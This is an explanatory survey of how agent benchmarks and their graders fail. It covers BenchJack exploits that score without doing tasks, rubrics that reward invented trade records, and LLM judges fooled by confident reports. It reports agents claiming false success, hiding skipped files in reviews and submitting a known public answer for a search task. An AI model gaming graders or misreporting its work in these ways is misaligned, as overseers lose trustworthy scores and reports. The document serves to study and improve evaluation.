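FieldWorkArena, one of the eight benchmarks, took hardly any effort to pass. Its grader never compared a submission with the correct answer, so an empty submission passed all 890 tasks, according to the newsletter article *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*. The other attacks had to exploit the software around the tasks.

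*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing system, and applies it to ten benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total. The benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, but not GAIA or τ-bench.

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material that a test-taker controls. It then searches for faults, guided by a list of known types. Finally, it writes, runs and improves a program designed to earn as many points as possible without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

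These programs achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. They scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because its tasks are too varied for a single exploit. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a major flaw. Some benchmarks had two.

| Class of fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with it as a major flaw |
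|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent controls | 2 |
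| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The checks are easier to satisfy than the task | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the submission steers an LLM judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

The silent agent's passes on τ-bench would fall under gaps in the evaluation logic. Prompt injection, which let a constant reply win on chatbot leaderboards, was not a major flaw in any of the ten benchmarks, probably because most of them grade with tests or scripts.

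The count of 219 faults is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because most of them affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Fixing dozens of single-task faults barely changes the share of tasks that can be exploited, while one fault that affects every task can make the whole benchmark exploitable.

### How well repairs worked

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack found. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits, and the exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

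The paper attributes the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. If an agent works in the same environment as its grader, a patch can block one way of interfering but leaves the shared environment in place. Benchmarks with strong isolation and strictly structured outputs were easier to repair.

The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four more securely designed benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After at most three rounds, the exploitable share was zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two. These four had responded best to the first patch, so their results don't predict how the other six would do.

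An exploitable share of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. How much an auditor finds depends on its skill and effort. The April audit exploited 73% of OSWorld and the May audit more than 90%, before any repairs. A different auditor might find an exploit in the patched version. The exploitable share doesn't measure whether a patched grader still passes correct work. A team would have to test that separately with known good solutions.

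### What a high floor or an exploit implies about published scores

The do-nothing agent and BenchJack both earn points without doing the tasks, but their scores have different uses. The do-nothing score is a floor that any agent can reach without trying to cheat. A weak agent that gives up on a refund request gets the same credit as the do-nothing agent, so the floor matters even on a leaderboard where nobody cheats.

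BenchJack's score is a lower limit on how far someone can deliberately raise that floor, since a better auditor could raise it further. Earning those points requires finding the fault and using it. BenchJack had advantages that an agent in an ordinary evaluation may lack: it could study the benchmark's code, it had a list of fault types, and its explicit goal was to score without solving tasks. Still, it runs on a commercially available coding agent, so the skill required is not rare.

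Neither result shows that any published score was earned this way. A benchmark can be 100% exploitable while every entry on its leaderboard reflects real work. To find out how scores were earned, researchers have to examine what the agents did, as some have for ordinary agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between what a benchmark makes possible, what an agent did, and what its score means. In a case that covers all three, the task was to search for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 inputs in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent's record shows that it submitted a 60-comparison network that was already public, and the grader gave it full marks for the search.

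## Rubrics that score the form of a report and not its truth

An agent that collects or analyses data usually submits a report on its work with the result. A rubric can award points for complete fields, a tidy file and a detailed log, all of which a program can check without knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' scorer gave invented trade records the same mark as correct ones, and the breakdown they published shows how this happened.

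### A correctness score without the correct answer

In the ComtradeBench benchmark, the agent downloads trade records from a simulated data service that spreads them over many pages. Depending on the task, the service also returns errors, repeats rows or mixes in summary rows. The agent must fetch every page, retry failed requests and clean the data. It then submits the records, a metadata file describing them, and a log of the run.

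The scorer is an ordinary program that awards up to 100 points in six categories. The largest category, correctness, is worth 30 points and compares the number of lines in the submitted file with the `row_count` that the agent wrote in its own metadata. An agent passes this check if it invents 2,345 rows and reports that number. The robustness category similarly rewards a log entry about a retry, whether or not the retry recovered any records. No category compares the submitted records with the true ones, although the benchmark generates its data from a random seed and can reproduce the correct set exactly.

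Zhang and colleagues sent this scorer three prepared submissions, all with the same log and the same metadata layout. The first contained no records. The second contained 2,345 invented rows with the right columns, plausible values and made-up record numbers. The third contained the correct set of records.

| Category | Maximum | Empty file | Invented records | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
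| Correctness | 30 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Completeness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Efficiency | 15 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Observability | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Total, as a share of 100 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| F1 against the true records | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is an independent measure. F1 combines precision, the share of submitted records that are correct, with recall, the share of correct records that the agent submitted:

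F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that submits only correct records but misses 30% of the true ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82. Duplicates and summary rows count as errors, so an agent can't raise its F1 by padding the file. The invented set contained no true records, so its F1 was zero.

The empty file got full marks for completeness. It lost 12 points for correctness, which triggered a rule that halves the efficiency and observability scores, but it still scored almost two thirds of the total points.

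The researchers also tried the reverse, pairing correct records with metadata that contradicted them. This lowered the score by 0.398, whereas inventing the records behind consistent metadata did not lower it at all. That run used a smaller task with 25 records, on which the correct set normally scored 0.980 and an empty file scored 0.645. The correct records with contradictory metadata would therefore have scored about 0.58, which is lower than the empty file.

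### Rescoring agents against the true records

On the published leaderboard, agents built on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Replacing the rubric with F1 would not have separated them. The software around the model handled retries, duplicates and submission, so on the task the researchers re-examined, seven models produced byte-identical files, which each scored 0.987 on the rubric and 1.000 on F1.

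The researchers then left those steps to the models and scored every submission both ways. The table gives averages over five runs on one task, in which the service repeats some rows.

| Model | Rubric score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
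| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The rubric ranked the four models that always submitted the correct records above the three that didn't, but the gaps between scores were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 higher than GPT-5, although both were right every time. GPT-5 scored only 0.15 higher than GPT-4o, which was not always right. Llama got more than half marks without submitting any correct records.

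F1 has limits as a measure of ability. With more help from the software, Llama fetched about 83% of the records, but it submitted an empty set when it had to write them all out itself. Its F1 score of zero reflects trouble both copying out data and handling faults.

In 30 further runs of the same task, GPT-4o submitted a perfect set of records 14 times and an empty one 16 times. In each failed run, it kept requesting page 0 of a service whose pages start at 1, then gave up, declared zero rows and wrote in its log that it could not fetch the data. The rubric's scores for the prepared submissions suggest that inventing records instead of admitting failure would have raised its score by about a third of the total marks. GPT-4o did not invent records in any of the 16 failed runs, so the experiment shows only that the rubric would reward doing so.

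The rubric also produced a false finding in the researchers' own experiment. Their plan, fixed in advance, predicted that faults that worsen as an agent succeeds would do more harm than constant faults of the same average severity. GPT-5's rubric score was 0.011 lower under the worsening faults, a small but statistically significant difference that met the plan's criterion for success. When the researchers rescored the same runs with F1, the difference disappeared.

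This type of rubric seems to be uncommon among well-known benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, including their own, and found that only ComtradeBench's relied purely on form and self-description. Six mainly check outcomes, such as test results or the final state of a database, and one checks function calls against a specification. The ninth, ToolBench, uses an LLM judge with no correct answer to consult. The researchers expect it could pass a well-formed but made-up answer, but they didn't test this. They ran four of the nine scorers on prepared submissions and classified the other five from their source code.

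### Editing the evidence beneath a conclusion

A grader with the correct answer would have rejected the invented trade records, but it may still give full marks to a correct answer that the agent did not get from the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested for this by changing the data and rerunning the same agents.

Their main experiment used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. For each question, Zhang and Li prepared three altered versions of the data:

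- A null edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames identifiers. The evidence stays the same, so the score should too.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence for the answer, in this case by deleting PECAM1 from the dataset.
- A flip makes the data support a different option. Here it swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so that PAX7 appears to identify the cells.

They confirmed every edit by recalculating the statistic that determines the answer, such as the difference in a gene's average activity between endothelial cells and all other cells.

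All sixteen runs answered the PECAM1 question correctly on the original data. After the deletion, all sixteen still answered PECAM1 and got full marks. One agent noted that the gene was missing from the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left". After the flip, eleven runs kept PECAM1 and got full marks, while the five that answered PAX7, as the altered data indicated, got zero.

Zhang and Li then gave the runs to two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge received the question, the original answer key, a shortened transcript of the analysis and the final answer, but was not told that the data had been edited. The table shows the average change in each grader's score, on a 0-to-1 scale, and how often a run that followed the flipped data outscored one that did not. Ties count as half, so a grader that favored neither kind of run would get 0.5 in the last column.

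| Grader | Null edit | Withdrawal | Flip | Run that follows the flip scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's answer key | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Opus judge | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT judge | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Opus judge, told that matching the key is not enough | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT judge, told that matching the key is not enough | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

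The null edits, which serve as the negative control, moved the Opus judge's score by only 0.06, so its shifts of 0.25 and 0.44 under the other edits are more than noise. But the last column shows that it responded to the flip in the wrong direction. Its scores moved because it marked down agents that changed their answers to fit the new data and so departed from the answer key. With the revised instructions, its scores moved less after a flip but usually favoured the agent that had followed the evidence, so a team that checked only whether the score moved would have preferred the original instructions, which were worse.

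The design makes a poor result likely, since a judge with an outdated answer key can be expected to prefer the outdated answer. In ordinary use the key and the data agree, so an agent that follows the data reaches the key's answer. The fault matters when agents can reach that answer without the data, as these agents could. The three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their runs gave the right answer on the original data, changed the answer or reported a problem when the data was withdrawn, and followed the data when it was flipped.

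A scientist might also be right to distrust a dataset in which PAX7 identifies endothelial cells. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed biologically ordinary flips only slightly more often than flips in general (67% versus 61%). On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the flip from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

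Even with the revised instructions, both judges still gave some credit for the original answer after Zhang and Li had removed the evidence for it. The study is small, and no human experts checked the judges' ratings.

A judge that never receives the source material is less able to check whether a reply is true. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had to answer from three retrieved passages. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't include this information, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it flagged the reply when it could also read the passages.

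Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho compared three judges, with and without the source, on a larger set of claims with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

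Adding a reference answer was less helpful. It helped on questions with a single answer, but when the judges assessed news summaries, showing them a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. One plausible reason is that good summaries can differ in many ways, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily an error.

### Confident accounts of failed actions

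An agent's closing message can mislead a judge even when the transcript contains evidence of failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to book a flight and got an error from the tool because the payment amounts did not add up. The agent told the customer that it had "successfully booked" the flight. The judge could read the error message but still passed the conversation with a high score. τ-bench's own grader, which checks the database, failed it.

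The judge, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) with a general-purpose rubric, passed 9 of 52 failed τ-bench conversations. Quinn and colleagues then rewrote the rubric with an automatic search guided by other conversations with known outcomes. Its new criteria included whether the agent had completed the request and used its tools without errors. With this rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52. The three conversations it newly rejected were the false booking, one in which the agent described the savings from a downgrade it never made, and one in which the agent promised a certificate for an order it had never verified.

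Three conversations are too few to show that the new rubric is better, and the difference in agreement with the true outcomes was not statistically significant. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successful conversations. Youden's index is 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03 for the original rubric and 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 for the new one. Because this judge was barely informative, its results are poor evidence about stronger judges, but the three cases do show what kind of mistake to look for.

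*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines the same mistake on two agent benchmarks. It defines false success as an agent's claim to have finished a task when the state of the environment contradicts it. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. LLM judges that read the whole transcript tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of completion. On one of the benchmarks, AppWorld, some agents looked through an app's data without changing anything and then claimed to be done. The judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success, so an agent could gain credit for unproductive activity. Simple classifiers, including some based on word frequencies, detected false success reliably within each benchmark, which suggests that these runs have a recognisable style.

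A judge that reads only the agent's own account has even less evidence, so hiding the agent's steps does not solve the problem. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the goal and the final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, despite an instruction not to treat missing evidence as a sign of failure.

### Prose that carries little information

A report can also be accurate and still give its reader little information. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tests whether agents can update the user documentation of open-source software. Its rubrics avoid ComtradeBench's main fault. Each criterion specifies something the documentation must explain, such as which of two settings takes precedence, and an empty submission scores zero when the documentation needs a change. On a sample of 330 criteria, the scoring model agreed with human verdicts 93.9% of the time.

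These criteria mostly check whether the necessary information is present, so they may do little to penalise padding. Liu and colleagues therefore separately asked an LLM judge to identify submissions that were coherent but low in information, and it flagged 3.2% of all submissions. They then listed specific habits, such as redundant paraphrases, unnecessary explanations, excessive bullet points and heavy use of em dashes, and asked the judge to flag any submission with at least two. It flagged 7.6%.

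Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges may miss such prose during scoring. The two figures support this only weakly. A useful page can contain many bullet points and em dashes, so the second prompt may have flagged some informative submissions. The researchers report no human count of padded submissions, so neither prompt has a known error rate. Two of them also work for a company that builds documentation agents. The comparison does show that the judge's count depended heavily on how the prompt described the problem.

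### Nonsense essays with high marks

Automated essay scoring had a similar problem years before LLM judges. Les Perelman, a critic of these systems, helped create BABEL, a program that turns three keywords into a meaningless essay full of obscure words. The testing company ETS uses a system called e-rater in scoring essays for a graduate admissions exam. In 2014, Perelman showed that e-rater consistently gave BABEL essays a 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, according to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020).

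Neural scorers had the same fault. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) reports that two of them gave one BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30. Neither scorer checked whether the sentences made sense. Impressive vocabulary does not fully explain the marks, because one of the scorers counted rare words such as "legerdemain" against the essays and common words such as "celebration" in their favour.

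Language models have since made it much easier to produce fluent text with little substance. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to score essays by several language models higher than human raters did. E-rater had agreed well with human raters on essays by people, whose grammar and ideas tend to be good or bad together. The models wrote almost flawless sentences with shallow content, so good grammar was no longer a sign of good ideas. Testing specialists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure.

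## Replacing a working grader with broken ones

A team that never tests its grader with nonsense can still check whether the results look right. Stronger models should score higher, and the scores should be neither all high nor all low. Shahidi and colleagues built a system at Meta that relies on this check, then replaced its grader with five broken ones to see which faults the check would catch.

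### Accepting a benchmark because its ranking looks right

The system, Benchmark Factory, uses an LLM agent to assemble coding benchmarks from changes that Meta's engineers have already merged. In each task, the coding agent under test gets the title and summary of a change, along with the code as it was just before that change. GPT-5.5 then scores the agent's patch from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the merged one. The score needed to pass ended up between 60 and 80 on the five benchmarks.

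Nobody labels individual tasks. Instead, the team runs four models and sorts them into tiers beforehand, using release order and public results. For most of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 shared the middle, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. The system accepts a benchmark if it satisfies two rules:

- Every model passes at least 5 percentage points more tasks than each model in a lower tier.
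- Every pass rate lies between 0.10 and 0.85.

The ordering rule covers five pairs of models, because the two in the middle have no required order.

If a benchmark breaks a rule, the LLM agent may draw different tasks, change the prompt or, as a last resort, move the pass mark, and then try again. These adjustments could fit a benchmark to the quirks of four particular models, so the researchers also tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and may have favoured its own patches, but that can't explain the difference between the two Opus 4.7 settings.

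The researchers also shuffled results among the models to simulate equally good ones. The rules accepted at most 0.22% of single attempts, so luck alone rarely satisfies them.

### Five broken graders

The team had not stored the patches from the original runs. In October 2026, it therefore ran four models on 56 new tasks for one of the benchmarks, this time with Opus 4.8 at the top, and rescored the patches with each broken grader:

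- **Shuffled references:** the grader compares each patch with the merged patch from another task.
- **Self-report:** the grader reads the agent's account of its work and never sees the code.
- **No reference:** the grader sees the patch and the task description, but not the merged patch.
- **Length only:** the score depends on length alone.
- **Lenient pass mark:** the real grader's scores stay the same, but 10 points are enough to pass.

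The table gives each model's pass rate on the 51 or 52 tasks with usable results. The last column uses mean scores instead of pass rates.

| Grader | Top model | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Bottom model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 |
| Shuffled references | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Self-report | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 5 of 5 |
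| No reference | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 5 of 5 |
| Length only | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 3 of 5 |
| Lenient pass mark | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |

All five broken graders failed the rules. Shuffling the references reduced every score to zero, which any team would notice. The length-only grader produced believable pass rates and failed only because it put two pairs in the wrong order. The lenient pass mark can't affect the last column, since the mean scores still come from the real grader.

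Surprisingly, the self-report and no-reference graders ordered all five pairs correctly. They failed only because their pass rates were above 0.85.

Both graders were nevertheless poor at telling good patches from bad ones. The real grader failed 27% of the top model's patches, while the self-report grader failed only 4%. If the real grader's verdicts are correct, the self-report grader passed at least 85% of the top model's bad patches and at least 72% of the bottom model's. The no-reference grader passed everything the top model wrote, so its Youden's index for that model is zero. A grader can therefore rank the models correctly while providing almost no information about whether a given patch is good.

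Four models are too few to make this result conclusive. A random ranking would put all five pairs in the right order one time in twelve. The two graders also scored the same patches, so their successes are not independent.

### How close the check came to failing

Shahidi and colleagues report that the self-report grader passes their rules when the pass mark is exactly 94, so that mark would have hidden the grader's fault. Their system leaves changes to the pass mark until last and has a human review every acceptance. But while the system was building the first benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The LLM agent mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The team later retracted the resulting acceptance.

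The real grader also failed the original ordering rule on the new tasks, because two of its five gaps were only 0.019, or one task out of 52. Before rescoring the patches, the researchers had chosen a looser rule, which excuses a missed margin if the mean scores put at least four of the five pairs in the right order. The real grader passed this rule and the broken ones still failed. However, a random ranking would meet the four-pair condition a quarter of the time, and the length-only grader missed it by one pair.

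The researchers describe their rules as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a valid benchmark. With only 52 tasks, a working grader failed the original ordering rule, so that rule is not a necessary condition for a benchmark of this size. They treat such cases as a reason for human review.

The negative controls gave clearer evidence that the real grader works. It passed no comment-only patches, patches from other tasks or padding in 142 attempts at each, so its true pass rate for each type is probably below about 2%. It also passed the merged patch every time, but this is an easy test because the merged patch is the reference.

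Engineers at Meta reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts on ordinary patches and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a patch on a task whose description omitted details of the merged patch, such as an item's priority. The real grader therefore seems to err by rejecting good work, so some of the "bad" patches in the calculation above may have been fine. The engineers could see the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

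### What an agent's own account reveals

The self-report grader's correct ranking has two plausible explanations. Agents may admit some of their failures, and stronger models have fewer to admit. Or stronger models may write more convincing accounts, whatever they have done. The Meta experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agents' self-reports can be informative. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents' claims against an independent check on robot-manipulation tasks. The three systems it compared claimed success on 88 to 98% of their successful attempts and 15 to 34% of their failed ones. A grader that accepted these claims would have a Youden's index between 0.61 and 0.83.

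On other tasks, agents disclose much less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. This share ranged from 59% to 96% across models, so a grader that relied on the reports would favour models that concealed more.

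An agent's report can also mislead without any obvious falsehood. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update never received the changes.

In a small demonstration with 40 tasks, Shahidi and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by instructing Opus 4.8 to make no edits and then claim success. The grader could read the patch and the transcript, and the pass rate fell from 76% to zero. A self-report grader would have had only the false claim as evidence.

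*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) tested an LLM evaluator without giving it a reference answer. The evaluator ran only the final checks listed in the instructions. It never consulted the live data, which would have settled the question and made up for the missing reference.

### Judging one output and ranking many agents

A grader can be good at judging single outputs but bad at ranking agents, or the reverse. Suppose agent A does good work 70% of the time and agent B does so 50% of the time.

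One judge passes 60% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, whichever agent wrote them, so it is wrong on 40% of outputs. The pass-rate formula gives A a score of 0.54 and B a score of 0.50, which is the correct order. However, the gap is not twice its standard error until each agent has done about 1,200 tasks.

Another judge passes 95% of good outputs from both agents, but it passes 5% of A's bad outputs and 50% of B's. It is right on 84% of outputs overall. Yet A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.73, which is the wrong order, and adding more tasks only makes that order look more certain.

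The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on how the errors are distributed among agents. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges each score answers from 63 chatbots, then compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes. Judges that did better on single answers were not always better at ranking. Some small models trained to score answers ranked the chatbots about as well as much larger general-purpose models.

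With pass/fail grading, a judge that treats all agents alike ranks them correctly if its Youden's index is above zero and there are enough tasks. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating all agents alike isn't enough when quality has three or more levels. Suppose outputs are worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and a judge scores them 0, 1.8 and 2. An agent whose work is always worth 1 point gets an average of 1.8. An agent whose work is worth 2 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise gets 1.2, which is its true average, so the judge ranks the better agent lower. The mean scores in the Meta experiment come from a 0-to-100 scale, so the pass/fail guarantee doesn't cover them.

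A grader can also rank agents correctly but score them all too high or too low. When Shahidi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader on two other benchmarks, the ranking of agents stayed the same, but the scores rose by about 11.5 points. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, measures the size of its judge's errors separately from the judge's correlation with human graders, because a judge that is uniformly too strict can still correlate highly with them.

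### A near-perfect ranking from failed patches

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) provides a larger example of a grader that is better at ranking patches than at judging each one. Before seeing any patch, an LLM agent explores the code and writes a list of criteria for solving the task. A second model then checks each patch against the list. Neither model runs tests or sees the reference patch, although that patch's line count determines roughly how many criteria the agent writes.

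The researchers graded 7,291 patches that fifteen coding systems produced for SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks with both passing and failing patches, the grader scored a random passing patch higher than a random failing one 83% of the time on average, counting ties as half. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

They then ranked the systems using only patches that had failed the tests. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by share of tasks solved (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), partly because better systems fail less badly. Among the weakest system's failed patches, 3.8% passed some or all of the tests for the requested change, compared with 29.8% for the strongest.

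The same pattern makes the grader less useful for deciding whether to accept a patch from a strong system. The average scores of passing and failing patches differed by 0.48 for the weakest system and only 0.06 for the strongest. OpenAI found faults in this benchmark's tests, so some of the failing patches may be correct.

### When more verdicts don't help

Poor verdicts only sometimes average out to a good ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five LLM judges 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. No judge agreed closely with the individual votes (Cohen's kappa was between 0.05 and 0.30). The judges varied much more in how well their rankings of nine chatbots matched the human ranking. Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs two rankings put in the same order with how many they reverse, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

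Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both reached 0.89. For 22 of the 23 chatbot pairs with a clear human preference, each judge reliably reproduced that preference with 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna, at 0.17, failed to do so for 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts per pair. Its errors favoured particular chatbots, and averaging does not remove such a bias. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor results. The votes measure people's preferences, so a judge that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong about quality.

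Inconsistent verdicts are a less serious problem. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), they often occur on pairs that are close in quality and matter least for recovering a ranking. Inconsistent verdicts do matter when a team needs to choose between two similar agents.

### Twelve versions of one model

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, left the judges unchanged and made the agent worse instead. They ran twelve versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 customer-service agent on τ²-bench, all with the same prompt and tools. The versions differed only in settings such as sampling temperature and limits on output length and number of steps. Some limits were so tight that the agent stopped mid-task.

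An LLM judge read the full transcripts, including tool calls, and rated the service from 1 to 7. A second LLM played the customer and rated its satisfaction after reading only the conversation. Three people also rated their satisfaction on a sample of 150 conversations. The benchmark's own check of the outcome was the independent measure. The table shows the published results averaged within each group.

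| Versions | Tasks completed | LLM judge | LLM customer | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 good | 66% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 medium | 64% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 degraded | about 5% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The judge separated the four degraded versions from the other eight without error. This was an easy test, because the good and medium versions performed almost equally well and the degraded ones hardly worked. Across the twelve versions, a free check of whether the conversation had finished correlated slightly better with task success (0.87) than the judge did (0.80).

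Human satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the agent had completed the task. One degraded version stopped after six steps and completed no tasks, but the human raters gave it 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest score of the twelve versions. Across the 150 conversations, they were satisfied with 17 of the 64 successes and 23 of the 86 failures, or about 27% of each. Their satisfaction therefore gave almost no information about success, with a Youden's index of about zero. The raters had followed their instructions, which asked them to rate how the service felt, not whether it solved the problem.

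### Good at large differences, poor at small ones

Bodhwani and colleagues also compared 25 agents from six providers on the same benchmark. Four LLM judges ranked the agents much as the outcome check did, with Spearman correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did less well on single conversations, scoring a random successful conversation higher than a random failed one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

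The LLM customer's results resemble those of Meta's self-report grader, but come from 25 agents instead of four. On single conversations it did no better than chance (49%). Yet when two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Its ratings still carried some information about single conversations, since the conversations it rated as satisfying failed somewhat less often than average (33% versus 40%).

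All of these rankings became unreliable when agents had similar success rates. Among the top 11 agents, the four judges' correlations with the outcome check fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was statistically significant. The main judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, compared with 0.9% of pairs with larger differences.

Some of that 31% may come from errors in the outcome check. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points, so it is often unclear which of two agents with similar rates is better. The airline tasks also use the kind of check that let a silent agent pass the original τ-bench.

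Averaging the four judges' scores left the error rate at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the similar pairs unranked. In the top half of the field, 55% of all pairs were this similar.

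## Agents working towards a grader that is wrong

The team at Meta broke its grader after the agents had finished, so the agents couldn't respond to the faults. In everyday use, they often can. A coding agent runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, and developers may run the agent many times and keep the highest-scoring result. If the grader is flawed, this raises the score faster than it raises quality.

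### Why more effort widens the gap

Suppose an agent writes n patches for one task and submits the one with the highest score. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A patch that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρ × s. The best score among n independent attempts has an expected value m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. So for the submitted patch,

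expected score = m(n), expected quality = ρ × m(n), gap = (1 − ρ) × m(n).

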